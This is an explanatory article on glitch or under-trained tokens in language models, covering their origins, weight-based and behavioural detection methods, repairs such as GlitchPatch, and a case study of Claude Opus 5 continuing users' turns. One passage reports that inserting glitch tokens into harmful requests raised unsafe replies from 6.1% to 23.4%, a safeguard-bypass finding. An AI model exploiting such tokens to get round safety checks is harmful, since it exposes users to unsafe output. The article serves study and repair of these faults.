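*SolidGoldMagikarp III*, the third post in the series, traces most of the strings to particular websites, games and programs. SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan, RandomRedditorWithNo, Adinida, Smartstocks and davidjl123 are users of r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards by posting one number after another. All six names appear in its table of the most active members.

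Ten tokens come from Kerbal Space Program, a game about building rockets. "ForgeModLoader" comes from Minecraft log files, and "PsyNetMessage" probably comes from Rocket League log files. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" and "quickShip" appear in the code of an online shop, apparently on a page selling a dress. Another group comes from the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons.

Byte-pair encoding will create a token for a user name, just as it does for a word, if the name appears often enough. Those appearances can come from very few sources. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary has tokens for long runs of "ÃÂ", which result from a text-encoding error. In *Glitch Token Catalog* (2024), the LessWrong user Lao Mein traces the longest runs to old comments on a single website, where a few dozen pages contain more than 600,000 such characters.

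Lao Mein searched OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, for the tokens. "EStreamFrame" and "assetsadobe" appeared in none of its 20,610 files, "catentry" in four and "UCHIJ" in five. Rumbelow and Watkins had already suggested that such tokens were rare or missing because the developers filtered the model's training text more strictly than the text they used to build the tokenizer. The stricter filtering would have removed logs, shop code and pages of numbers.

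### The explanation by mismatched data

A token that is missing from the model's training text still has a row in the embedding, but training changes an input row only when its token occurs. Land and Bartolo explain that the row otherwise stays near its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the developers use weight decay, which makes all affected weights slightly smaller at each step. GPT-J fits this account well, because its anomalous tokens lie about sixteen times closer to the centroid than an average token.

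GPT-2 is more complicated because it uses one table for both embedding and unembedding. An absent token's row does move there, since the model scores every vocabulary entry each time it predicts a token. In simple gradient descent, the change to the row $u_w$ of a token $w$ that is not the correct answer is

$$\Delta u_w = -\eta\, p(w)\, h$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $p(w)$ the probability the model gave the token and $h$ its final vector. An absent token is never the correct answer, so every step pushes it away from $h$, though less and less as $p(w)$ approaches zero. All absent tokens receive similar pushes and end up in a similar place. That place can be close to the centroid or far from it, and in GPT2-xl the anomalous tokens are among the farthest. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that nearness to the centroid might prevent copying, but three models are too few to test this.

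The same training also teaches a model never to write a token that is absent from the training data. The model can therefore fail to repeat such a token because the token's input vector does not identify the string or because its output score is always too low. The repetition tests don't distinguish between these two causes.

The best evidence for the mismatch comes from models that share a tokenizer but have different training data. Land and Bartolo selected the most suspicious 2% of each model's vocabulary and counted the tokens that the model almost never repeated, even when given prompts designed to make repetition easy.

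| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed among those tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 of 993 |

GPT-NeoX and its tokenizer were trained on the same dataset, and the model has very few anomalous tokens. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it has nearly eighteen times as many. Even " SolidGoldMagikarp" fails the test only in GPT-J and Phi-2, not in GPT-2, the model OpenAI made the vocabulary for. The models also differ in size and design, so the counts don't isolate the effect of the training data, but the pattern is hard to explain without it. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) still gives the mismatch between tokenizer and training data as the underlying mechanism.

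### Tokens the mismatch does not explain

Some tokens would be under-trained even if the two datasets were identical. When byte-pair encoding merges two tokens into a longer one, it keeps the shorter ones in the vocabulary. For example, the tokenizer builds "fortunately" and "unfortunately" from "ortunately" (ID 4690). Although both words are common, the tokenizer nearly always completes the merge, so the model rarely receives "ortunately" by itself. In GPT-2 it behaves like a glitch token. Similarly, " TheNitrome" (42089) merges into " TheNitromeFan" (42090), and their neighbouring IDs suggest that the shorter string rarely occurred without the longer one.

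Not every such fragment is a glitch token. " volunte", from "volunteer", works normally in GPT-2, perhaps because misspellings and line breaks make it appear as a separate token often enough. The search of OpenWebText found similar cases for " practition". It occurs in 13 files, mostly in misspellings and rare forms like "practitioning", because "practitioner" and "practitioners" have their own tokens.

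Other tokens on the list are common. The token ".[" occurs in 20,604 of the 20,610 files, mainly where a Wikipedia footnote follows a full stop. In *Glitch Token Catalog*, Lao Mein therefore proposes that glitches depend on whether a token helps to predict the text around it. A footnote bracket or a run of "ÃÂ" gives no information about the next word, so the model learns to ignore it. When someone then asks what the token means, the model has learned little that it can use to answer, however often the token appeared in training.

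This idea is plausible for some tokens, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes mostly from reading GPT-2's completions, with no comparison to equally common tokens that are informative. The list of tokens also came from failures of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, while the counts came from a reconstruction of GPT-2's data. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* calls the punctuation tokens borderline cases. A model may simply have trouble copying a stray bracket inside quotation marks.

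### The readable string and the vector behind it

The fault also appeared in models that don't use GPT-2's vocabulary. Willison, in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl*, describes a user asking GPT-4 in June 2023 to repeat " davidjl" with its leading space. The model wrote "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The string is a single token, which Willison suggests may come from the username davidjl123, who led r/counting with 163,477 posts. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many tokens of this kind and then could not tell the input from their own wrong version of it, so asking the model to check its answer is no safeguard. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, notes similar failures since then, such as with " Nameeee" in DeepSeek's models.

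A person who sees " SolidGoldMagikarp" above a column recognises "solid", "gold" and Magikarp, a fish from the Pokémon games. The model receives only row 43453 of its embedding matrix, not the spelling. If training has hardly changed that row, a value in the column describes how the model responds to a nearly arbitrary vector. Even if an attribution score correctly shows that the token had a large effect on the output, it would be wrong to conclude that the model had responded to gold or to Pokémon.

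A model can fail to repeat an anomalous token but succeed when the tokenizer splits the same string differently. "rawdownload" is a single anomalous token, but with a space in front the tokenizer divides it into " raw" and "download". Users reported in the discussion of *SolidGoldMagikarp II* that ChatGPT failed on the string inside quotation marks, where no space precedes it, but repeated it correctly without them. In another user's test, text-davinci-003 received "SolidGoldMagikarp" immediately after the word "string", with no space, and answered "solid sectarian". The tokenizer had probably produced a normal token, "Solid", and an anomalous one, "GoldMagikarp", and the model repeated only the first correctly.

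The vectors of these tokens can carry some meaning. When a reader asked text-davinci-003 for words associated with " gmaxwell", the user name of a Bitcoin developer, the list began with "Cryptocurrency, Blockchain, Bitcoin". ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182", which may come from the numbers that surround such names on r/counting. For " SolidGoldMagikarp", text-davinci-003 listed words such as "Disperse, Allocate, Circulate". This matches the earlier answers, so the model consistently treated the vector as a word about distribution, though that consistency doesn't prove that it read the string.

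### Readings of the outputs as a hidden character

Some people thought these outputs revealed a character or a private language inside the model, not just a failed lookup. Two tokens attracted most of the attention: " petertodd", the user name of another Bitcoin developer, and " Leilan", a character from Puzzle & Dragons. GPT-3 wrote dark or hostile text about the first and described the second as a moon goddess who protects the Earth. LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* index lists a post by Watkins on the pair as late as December 2024. The argument for this view is that the themes recurred over many runs, that several unrelated tokens led to gods and myths, and that the strings themselves did not suggest such content.

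However, Leilan is a goddess in the game, so traces of training data could explain part of this. GPT-3 also kept confusing the two tokens, and in one story it named two brothers "Leilan and Leilan". Nearly identical vectors would explain this confusion more simply than a link between two characters. GPT-3's embedding was never public, but in GPT-J the anomalous tokens nearest the centroid are at most about 0.13 apart, while an average token is 1.00 from the centroid.

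The prompts also contributed to the strange outputs. One reader gave text-davinci-003 a list of the tokens, described them as a coded language that something had invented to express its internal state and objectives, and asked for a sentence in it. The model wrote "I am a powerful being" and went on to describe spreading its code across the universe. Another user suggested a control, so he sent the same prompt without the tokens. The answer began "I am a sentient being, striving to reach my highest potential".

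## Finding and repairing under-trained tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins had to prompt GPT-3 with its entire vocabulary to complete their list of glitch tokens. Some vocabularies are now five times as large, and anyone who reads a trace needs to know which tokens are unreliable. Land and Bartolo automated the search by examining the model's weights first and prompting only with the most suspicious tokens.

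### Checking the tokenizer

The first step, which doesn't need the model, is to test each ID on its own for canonical tokenization by decoding it and encoding the result.

Some tokens don't decode because they contain only part of a character, like the two pieces of the grinning-face emoji. Others decode to ordinary text, but the tokenizer encodes that text as different IDs. These tokens are unreachable, since no typed text produces them. The usual cause is a configuration error or a conflict between learned tokens and tokens that the developers added by hand. Cohere's Command R models, for example, have over 1,400 hand-added emoji tokens that their tokenizer never produces.

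Land and Bartolo leave both groups out of the later steps because a program can't easily build a text prompt around such a token. Their final counts therefore miss many untrained tokens. Thirteen of the 256 byte values never occur in valid UTF-8 text, so a token for one of them normally gets no training.

### Indicators in the weights

The next step is to rank the remaining tokens by how untrained their vectors look. The calculation depends on whether the model has separate embedding and unembedding tables or one table for both.

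With separate tables, the indicator is the length, or norm, of the token's row $e_i$ in the embedding:

$$\lVert e_i \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_k e_{i,k}^2}$$

The row of an absent token changes only through weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, for example, each training step multiplies the row by 0.99997, so about 5% of its original length remains after 100,000 steps. The rows of common tokens also decay, but they keep receiving updates. A short row therefore suggests an under-trained token.

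This reasoning fails when the model uses one table for both purposes, as GPT-2 does, but the rows of absent tokens then all move in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo take a set $R$ of tokens that are almost certainly unused, such as placeholder entries and impossible bytes, and average their rows in the shared table:

$$u_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} u_r$$

They then compute the cosine distance between this average and the row of each token $i$:

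$$d_i = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert u_i \rVert\, \lVert u_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

A distance near 0 means the row points in nearly the same direction as the unused rows, whatever its length. If $u_{\text{ref}}$ is (1, 0), the row (0.9, 0.1) has a distance of 0.006 and the row (0.2, 0.9) a distance of 0.78, so only the first looks suspicious.

In some models, particularly Gemma, all the rows are very similar, which could make this comparison less clear. Land and Bartolo tried subtracting the average row and, separately, removing the strongest shared direction, but neither helped consistently. In Gemma 2B, they confirmed 3,161 tokens using the plain distance, and 3,310 and 2,889 using the two adjusted versions.

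The developers of OLMo v1.7 supplied counts of how often each token occurred in its training data. In this model, the indicators closely tracked those counts, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones.

### Confirming the candidates

An unusual vector doesn't prove that the model mishandles the token, so Land and Bartolo test the most suspicious 2% of tokens with three prompts. The first describes a device that repeats its input exactly, gives 19 examples with the token, and asks for the next output. The second gives an example in which the answer begins by repeating the queried word, then asks what the token means. The third is a long row of copies of the token.

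The model generates three tokens after each of the three prompts. Land and Bartolo record the highest probability it gives the tested token at any of these nine positions, and they count the token as confirmed as under-trained if that probability is below 1%. This criterion is strict because the prompts repeat the token many times.

Testing only the 2% of tokens ranked most suspect by an indicator misses few of the under-trained ones, at least in OLMo v1.7. When Land and Bartolo tested all 49,575 eligible tokens, they confirmed 191 as under-trained. The top 2% contained 175 to 179 of these, depending on the indicator.

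Testing typically confirmed 5% to 50% of a model's candidates as under-trained, or 0.1% to 1% of its vocabulary. Qwen1.5 32B was well above this range, with 2,450 of 2,966 candidates confirmed. With so high a proportion, the model probably has more under-trained tokens that the 2% cutoff excluded. Models with the same vocabulary can also differ. Gemma 2B had 3,161 confirmed tokens, while Gemma 7B had only 800.

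The test can be wrong in both directions. Jamba, a model from AI21, gave its start-of-text token a probability of at most about $10^{-8}$, although the weights show that the token occurred in training. Training does not teach a model to output a token that appears only in inputs. Conversely, a model that repeats a token correctly after 19 examples may still misread it in an ordinary prompt.

For closed models, researchers can still find candidates in a published tokenizer. In Claude 2's tokenizer, Land and Bartolo looked for long tokens inside even longer ones, such as "CandidateFaciNum" inside "iCandidateFaciNum". They put these strings in code as a list of supposed passwords and asked the model to reformat the code without changing them. Claude 2.1 got some of them wrong. The Claude 3 models, which apparently use a different tokenizer, had no trouble with any of them.

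### Searching by behaviour

An alternative is to judge tokens mainly by what the model does with them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked models to repeat a string, spell it with hyphens and give its length. They called a token a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks, and found 7,895 such tokens in seven models.

Testing every token this way is slow, so the researchers built a program called GlitchHunter, which uses their observation that glitch tokens cluster in the embedding space. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours, divides the resulting network into clusters and tests 5% of the tokens in each one. It drops every cluster whose sample contains no glitch token, then divides the remaining tokens into clusters again, and repeats this until a round drops no clusters.

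GlitchHunter took 41 to 124 minutes per model, compared with 237 to 644 minutes for testing every token. Over 99% of the tokens it reported were glitch tokens, but it found only 63% of the known ones on average, and 45% in ChatGLM-6B. A glitch token surrounded by normal tokens is easy to miss, because a 5% sample of its cluster probably won't include it.

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, search for uncertainty instead. They ask the model to repeat a token $t$ and measure the entropy $H(t)$ of its prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. To avoid running the model on every token, they start from one token $t_0$ and estimate the entropy of its neighbours from the gradient:

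$$\hat{H}(t) \approx H(t_0) + \nabla H(t_0) \cdot (e_t - e_{t_0})$$

This linear estimate becomes less accurate with distance, so they apply it only to the 32 nearest neighbours. They measure the entropy of the eight with the highest estimates, move to the one with the highest measured entropy and repeat. A token counts as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it in three differently worded prompts.

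On average over ten models, 612 of the first 1,000 tokens tested were glitch tokens, about 10% more than the best earlier method found. The next 1,000 tests found only 368 more, for a total of 980. These figures measure how quickly the search finds glitch tokens, not how many it would miss. The search may also reach some tokens late, because entropy is low when a model confidently replaces a token with one particular wrong word, as ChatGPT seems to have done with the word "distribute".

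*GlitchProber* (2024) describes a classifier that examines the model's attention and MLP activations. It took 40% less time than existing methods, but it needs a sample of already tested tokens to train on.

Tang and colleagues test the whole vocabulary with GlitchQuiz, a newer set of prompts for three tasks, which are repeating, spelling and counting. Testing every token on all three means that a vocabulary of 262,144 entries needs at least 786,432 answers. They find far more glitch tokens than Land and Bartolo did, partly because they define the term much more broadly.

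### Rare tokens with long vectors in gpt-oss

In GPT-J, the anomalous tokens lie close to the average vector. In OpenAI's gpt-oss, by contrast, about 936 tokens have very low norms, centred around 2. Nearly all are reserved special tokens or bytes that do not occur in valid text, as expected if weight decay had shrunk the unused rows.

But the tokens with the highest norms include rare junk as well as common words. The highest English ones are " accordingly" (246.7), " code" (243.7) and "ocode" (235.1), which is probably a piece of "pseudocode". In other languages, the highest are Abkhaz words and Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites, with norms of about 195 to 214. Entry 66183, the token with three Armenian letters and part of another character, has a norm of 198.8. The vectors for these tokens are far from the average vector and tend to point in similar directions. It is unclear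 why they are so long, since weight decay should have shortened them too if the model had never seen the tokens.

GPT-5's weights aren't public, but it shares its vocabulary with gpt-oss, so the gpt-oss norms can be used to choose which tokens to test on GPT-5. In September 2025, GPT-5 was asked four times to translate each of 49 high-norm Chinese tokens and name the language. It was right every time for 18 tokens and wrong every time for 19. Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, made no mistakes, so the strings themselves are readable.

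If GPT-5 consistently understood a token, it must have seen that token at least a few times in training. Across the models tested, tokens with more GitHub search hits tended to get more correct answers (rank correlation 0.448), which suggests that their frequency in training matters. In another test, when asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 wrote a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The input seems to have conveyed the word's rough meaning but not its spelling.

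### Why norm thresholds do not transfer

The norm of an unused embedding row depends on its starting value and on how the developers applied weight decay. Land and Bartolo found three practices among closely related models. GPT-NeoX and Pythia apply decay only to weights used in the current step, so the norms of their unused rows are small but clearly above zero. The first version of OLMo had no decay, and its input norms were not a usable indicator of under-trained tokens. OLMo v1.7 applies decay to the embedding, and the norms of its unused rows are close to zero.

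A cutoff that suits one of these models would therefore select too many tokens in another, or none. Land and Bartolo avoid this by ranking tokens within each model, but in gpt-oss the lottery phrases rank among the long rows instead of the short ones. Looking for short rows would find the reserved tokens but miss the phrases that GPT-5 misreads, while looking for long rows would also select " accordingly" and " code". Norms can help choose which tokens to test, but showing that the model misreads them requires observing its behaviour.

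### Why the counts differ

Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 bad tokens in Llama 3 8B, about 0.4% of its vocabulary. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size, Tang and colleagues counted 22,026, or 17.17%. Across their ten models, the share ranges from 11.86% to 19.50%.

One reason is that a token counts as a glitch token if it fails any one of the three GlitchQuiz tasks. The table puts each failing token in only one category.

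| Model | Fails repetition | Repeats but fails spelling | Fails only counting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11,733 | 4,846 | 5,447 | 22,026 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10,049 | 3,439 | 2,390 | 15,878 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16,884 | 6,822 | 5,745 | 29,451 |
| Mistral-7B | 3,058 | 1,342 | 1,840 | 6,240 |

Even counting only repetition failures, Tang and colleagues found about 21 times as many tokens in Llama 3.1 8B as Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B. Tang and colleagues' repetition test is much harder to pass. They give the model one instruction and require an exact copy, while Land and Bartolo give it many examples and accept any probability of at least 1%. An exact copy can fail for harmless reasons. For example, Land and Bartolo noticed that models often drop a leading space after a quotation mark, even with normal tokens. Tang and colleagues also include tokens with partial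 characters, which Land and Bartolo leave out.

Broad definitions of glitch tokens include some tokens that can't be under-trained. Li and colleagues found that, on average, 2% to 3% of all tokens in three collections of instructions and chats were ones they had labelled glitch tokens. Tokens that common in ordinary text must also occur often in training. Their list includes "wurden", a common German verb form, which Llama 2 13B repeated as "werden". They also count refusals, such as GPT-4 declining to repeat an offensive word.

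Tokens that fail only the counting task make up 15% to 29% of the glitch tokens that Tang and colleagues report. These failures are weak evidence of misreading, because the model repeated and spelled the same tokens correctly and only got the number of characters wrong. Skill at counting also seems to matter, since Llama-3.1-70B has fewer than half as many of these failures as Llama-3.1-8B, even though the two models share a vocabulary.

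Tang and colleagues argue that the failures depend on the token, because the models count the characters correctly for at least 80% of the tokens in each vocabulary. That rules out a complete inability to count. But the characters in a long or rare token are harder to count than those in a short, common one, even if the model has read both tokens correctly.

For someone inspecting a trace, repetition failures matter most, especially on tokens the model fails to repeat even after many examples. A spelling failure shows that the model can't retrieve a token's letters, which matters for questions about letters but much less for questions about meaning.

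### Deleting merge rules

An obvious remedy for a defective token is to make the tokenizer stop producing it. With BPE, this means deleting the merge that creates the token, so the model receives the smaller pieces instead. Tang and colleagues tried this for all the glitch tokens in two models.

| Result of deleting the last merge | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens fixed | 36.82% | 40.73% |
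| Normal tokens broken | 9.73% | 6.48% |
| Glitch share before | 17.17% | 11.86% |
| Glitch share after | 18.91% | 12.74% |

The vocabulary as a whole got worse because BPE builds long tokens out of shorter ones. In the toy vocabulary of the first section, deleting the merge l+o would also make "low" impossible, since the tokenizer builds "low" from "lo" and "w". In Qwen3.8-27B, the tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure". When Tang and colleagues deleted the merge for "rastructure", the tokenizer split "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model failed on a word it had handled correctly before.

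Deleting more merges, so that the tokens split into smaller pieces, broke more normal tokens without consistently fixing more defective ones. Llama did best with the deepest of the three levels of deletion tested, and Qwen with the middle one.

### Choosing a split for each token

After the tokenizer encodes the text, GlitchPatch replaces the ID of each known glitch token with other IDs that spell the same bytes. It does not change the merges. "Infrastructure" stays whole because the program acts only if "rastructure" appears as a token in the finished sequence.

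To choose the replacement, Tang and colleagues follow these steps for each glitch token:

1. Find the ways to spell the token with entries that passed all three tests, including entries that played no part in the token's own merges.
2. Rank these splits by how often the model fails on the pieces and on neighbouring pairs of pieces, with a small penalty for length, and keep the best eight.
3. Test each remaining split in complete prompts. Reject it if it fails any of three check questions, and score the others on twelve more prompts.
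4. Try the highest-scoring split on four new prompts. If it fails any of them, keep the original token.

The score in step 3 is

$$U = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12} - 2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - 0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8}$$

where $N_{\text{fix}}$ is the number of failed prompts that now succeed, $N_{\text{reg}}$ the number of successful prompts that now fail, $m_+$ the number that succeeded with the original token, and $\Delta$ the number of added tokens. Suppose the original token succeeds on four prompts, and a split with two extra tokens fixes six others but breaks one of the four. Its score is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.005 = −0.005, below the required 0.05, so the program rejects it. Without the broken prompt, the score would be 0.495.

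Across the ten models, GlitchPatch fixed 85.10% of the glitch tokens on average and reduced their share of the vocabulary from 14.88% to 2.27%. It broke no normal tokens because it never changes their IDs.

Most of the gain comes from choosing a split separately for each token. In three models, replacing every glitch token with the two pieces from its last merge fixed only 38% to 44% of them, and splitting them into single characters or bytes fixed at most 54%. For Qwen3.8-27B, the share fixed fell from 87.50% to 73.82% when only splits from the token's own merge history were considered.

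The 85% figure is for questions about repeating, spelling and counting. The program tested the same abilities, with different wording, to select the splits. The benefit was smaller on other tasks. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens in each of five models and asked the models to answer questions about a named thing, copy a sentence and complete code that contained the string. Average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%.

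The list of replacements is valid only for one version of a model, because further training can change which splits work. Rebuilding the list took 0.36 to 2.08 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

### Repairs inside the model

Other repairs change what happens after the token enters the model. GlitchProber corrects activations in the middle and later layers while the model runs. GlitchEdit mixes the defective token's embedding with those of normal tokens nearby. GlitchCleaner trains a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, that switches on when a listed token appears. Tang and colleagues compared all of them with GlitchPatch on the same ten models.

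| Method | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken, all models | Preparation | Added response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 24.63% | 382 | 2.19 hours | About 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.39% | 182 | 4.28 hours | None |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.73% | 713 | 10.41 hours | About 1% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.10% | 0 | 0.89 hours | Under 0.1% |

Every method breaks few normal tokens, at most 0.05% on average. This comparison comes from the GlitchPatch paper, which adapted the competing methods to its own test, so the size of GlitchPatch's lead needs independent confirmation. An internal repair can still be useful for tokens that cannot be re-split, such as the 5% of glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B that are single bytes or other short units.

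### What a successful repair implies

Re-splitting changes neither the text nor the model's weights. If the model then answers correctly, it already had the ability to do so. The problem must have come from the original token's embedding or from how the layers processed it.

When a model fails to repeat a token, the cause is ambiguous. The input vector may not identify the string, or the token's output score may always be too low. Splitting the string into different tokens can get around both problems, because the model can then read and copy familiar pieces instead of the defective token.

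Tasks that don't require writing the string give better evidence that the fault is in the input. With GlitchPatch, the share of relevant answers to questions about a named thing rose from 43.7% to 69.3%. Tang and colleagues also measured the models' loss on the 32 tokens that follow a glitch token in ordinary text, which fell by 3.8% on average. These tokens are the same with either split, so the change must come from how the model processed the string before them. Changing the token's embedding with GlitchEdit fixed more than half of the failures, which also suggests that the fault is in the input. But in models that share one table for input and output, this edit also changes the token's output score.

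Fixing a counting failure with a new split is much weaker evidence that the original token was defective, because smaller pieces make characters easier to count even in normal words. Zheng and colleagues found this when they split strings into single characters. Repaired counting failures don't explain the overall result, though, since GlitchPatch also fixed 82% of the tokens that had failed repetition.

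When a repair fails, the token may still be at fault, because the program can reject a split that would have worked. For about 5.6% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens, the program found possible splits, but none scored above its threshold. Lowering the threshold to zero raised the share of fixed tokens from 87.50% to 90.23%.

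## Telling a glitch token from other strange behaviour

A glitch token can make a model write unrelated text, answer the wrong question or repeat itself, but so can the form of the prompt, an output that has no matching token, a safety filter or a server error. A glitch token is a specific vocabulary entry, so a researcher can test for one by changing that entry while keeping the rest of the prompt the same, then keeping the entry and changing the rest.

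### A diagnostic order

Replies vary from run to run, so each test needs several runs, and so does the original prompt. The cheapest tests come first.

1. Look up the token IDs. A rare string that forms a single token, such as a username, is a suspect, especially if it is on a published list for that model. If the prompt contains only common words and marks, a defective token is unlikely.
2. Ask for a repetition in a new conversation. For DeepSeek's models, Willison gives a simple version with the instruction "Repeat the requested string and nothing else." If a different string comes back, the token may be defective. An exact copy suggests that the model can read it.
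3. Split the string differently. With an open model, supply other IDs that spell the same text. With a closed model, add or remove a space, although this also changes the text slightly. If the behaviour becomes normal, the original token is probably at fault.
4. Replace the string with a synonym or with another string that does the same job. If the odd behaviour continues, it doesn't depend on that token. If it stops here but continued in step 3, the word itself probably matters more than its tokens.
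5. Keep the string and change its surroundings, for example by putting it in an ordinary sentence or adding a system prompt. A defective token should cause trouble in most contexts. If the fault needs one particular context, look for its cause there.
6. If the weights are open, compare the token's embedding with those of unused tokens. A close match supports the diagnosis but doesn't prove it.

The "fortawesome" example from Tang and colleagues shows a weakness of adding a space to test for a glitch token. The model gave the right answer for "fort awesome", but the space might have helped because it made the text easier to read. GlitchPatch restored the right answer without changing the text, which suggests that the token caused the error.

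Step 3 can also reveal effects other than misread words. Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model and used another model to judge the replies. With the original tokens, 23.4% of the replies were unsafe, compared with 6.1% after GlitchPatch re-split the tokens.

### Claude Opus 5 and the unfinished message

On 27 July 2026, users of X began posting strange replies from Claude Opus 5, a new model from Anthropic. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) describes the prompt "see the below" followed by a dash. Opus 5 often answered it with a long text that had nothing to do with the user, and some of these texts looked like other people's prompts. Tang and colleagues cite Hruss's post as a sign that glitch tokens persist in current models, but they did not test Opus 5.

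The most systematic evidence comes from a personal blog. Austin’s Nerdy Things, in *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (2026), reports 649 calls through Amazon's Bedrock service and 720 through Anthropic's own API. With no system prompt, a message of just three hyphens often produced a complete essay, story or technical specification. An early round of 72 calls compared different messages:

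| Whole message | Average length of reply in tokens |
|---|---|
| `##` | 1,849 |
| Ten hyphens | 1,399 |
| `---` | 1,326 |
| `___` | 666 |
| `===` | 464 |
| `***` | 254 |
| `<hr>`, `<hr/>` and four other marks | 84–223 |
| `--` | 96 |
| `-` | 91 |
| `hi` | 34 |

Anthropic doesn't provide token IDs, so step 1 is impossible here, but step 4 helps. Most of the marks that got long replies are common in Markdown, a plain-text formatting system in which `##` starts a heading and `---` draws a horizontal line. A single defective token can't explain why several marks have the same effect, and marks this common are unlikely to be under-trained. The HTML tag `<hr>` draws the same line as `---` but got short replies, so the idea of a dividing line isn't the cause either.

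The blog's conclusion that valid Markdown grammar triggers the effect doesn't quite fit its results, because `>` and `1.` also have a function in Markdown (they start a quotation and a numbered list) and both got short replies. The long replies may instead depend on marks that usually separate or introduce parts of a document. The averages are too rough to settle this. They come from about five calls per message, and ten identical calls with `---` gave replies from 17 to 4,867 tokens long.

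### Evidence that the model continued the user's turn

Some replies began in the middle of a word or clause, as if Opus 5 were finishing the user's text. To test this, the blog's author sent a message with `---` on the first line and `layout: post` on the second, which is how the settings at the top of a blog file often begin. Replies started with `_id:`, `_title:` or `_categories:`, which extend the last word, "post", to "post_id", "post_title" or "post_categories". The model had evidently read the characters correctly, whereas we would expect a glitch token to make it misread them.

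An incomplete word wasn't enough to cause this. When the message was "The quick brown fo", all 12 replies pointed out that the text had been cut off. When a block of file settings was cut off at "title: The Carto", the model continued the title.

Changing the context, as in step 5, had a large effect. On Anthropic's API, `---` produced documents in 7 to 10 of 12 calls without a system prompt. With a system prompt saying that Claude was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, it produced none in 24 calls. If the prompt made no difference, a split as uneven as 7 of 12 against 0 of 24 would occur about once in 10,000 trials. The true rate of documents with the prompt could still be as high as about 12%.

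The wording of the system prompt mattered too. Documents still appeared in 9 of 12 calls with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and in 10 of 12 when the model reasoned before answering but had no system prompt. Using both that prompt and reasoning reduced the number to 1 of 12.

These results suggest that Opus 5 sometimes failed to treat the user's turn as finished and continued it, much as a base model continues any text. Hruss's variations fit this explanation, since "see the story below" produced a story and "see the math proof below" produced a proof. When users later asked the model why it had written such a text, it attributed the text to them. This is also consistent with the explanation, though a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence. The blog also describes two replies in which the model invented a user's message and then answered it, so the confusion over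 turns could happen within a reply as well.

It is less certain whether the model or the software around it was responsible. The blog rules out a fault in the serving template because no template could contain a continuation of the user's own words. That excludes leaked template text as the source of the replies, but the model would also be likely to continue the message if the request arrived without the marker that ends the user's turn. A missing marker is the less likely explanation, because the same setup gave normal replies to `<hr>` and to the incomplete sentence, and the effect appeared on both Bedrock and Anthropic's API, but users cannot check this.

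### Refusals and other false leads

Testing only one replacement can make an ordinary word look like a glitch token. In the same study, the heading "# Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of" led to a refusal in all 12 calls. Replacing "Cartographer" with "Blacksmith" reduced this to none in 12, but so did removing the number 447, and replacing "Maintenance" with "Survey" left one. The refusals therefore depended on the combination.

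Anthropic's API marked 10.7% of its 720 calls as refusals, almost all of them after unfinished documents. It withheld text that the model had already written in these calls, so a safety filter was probably the direct cause.

The content of a strange reply can also suggest the wrong cause. Some users thought Opus 5 was revealing other people's private conversations. Nicholls (2026), in *What Claude Saw Below*, considers this very unlikely. The supposed user messages contained Claude's favourite expressions, such as "load-bearing", and the replies in his account used details of his life from Claude's saved memory. A model trained on many conversations can write a plausible user message without copying one.

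### How strong the evidence is

The blog study is informal. Opus 5 itself ran the tests and drafted the analysis, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed the results and rejected two findings. Most comparisons use 12 or 24 calls, and some use only four. The blog doesn't report a repetition test, which would be a simple way to check whether Opus 5 could read `---` in an ordinary request.

In the comments on Hruss's post, some users could reproduce the effect only after using a different kind of dash, and one failed in more than 30 attempts on Claude's website but succeeded through the API. Hruss and Nicholls both also found the effect in the earlier Opus 4.8. The change of dash could mean that a particular token causes the effect, but that would not explain `##`.

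Nicholls could no longer trigger the behaviour reliably in Opus 5 after 2 August and suspected that Anthropic had patched it. He knew of no public comment from the company when he wrote his account, so the turn-boundary explanation rests on outside tests. It explains those test results better than a glitch token does, so it is premature to list Opus 5 as a glitch-token case.

### The seahorse emoji

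Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has no seahorse emoji. In 2025, users noticed that several models kept answering that one exists. When asked to show it, the models often wrote a different emoji, corrected themselves and tried again, sometimes many times.

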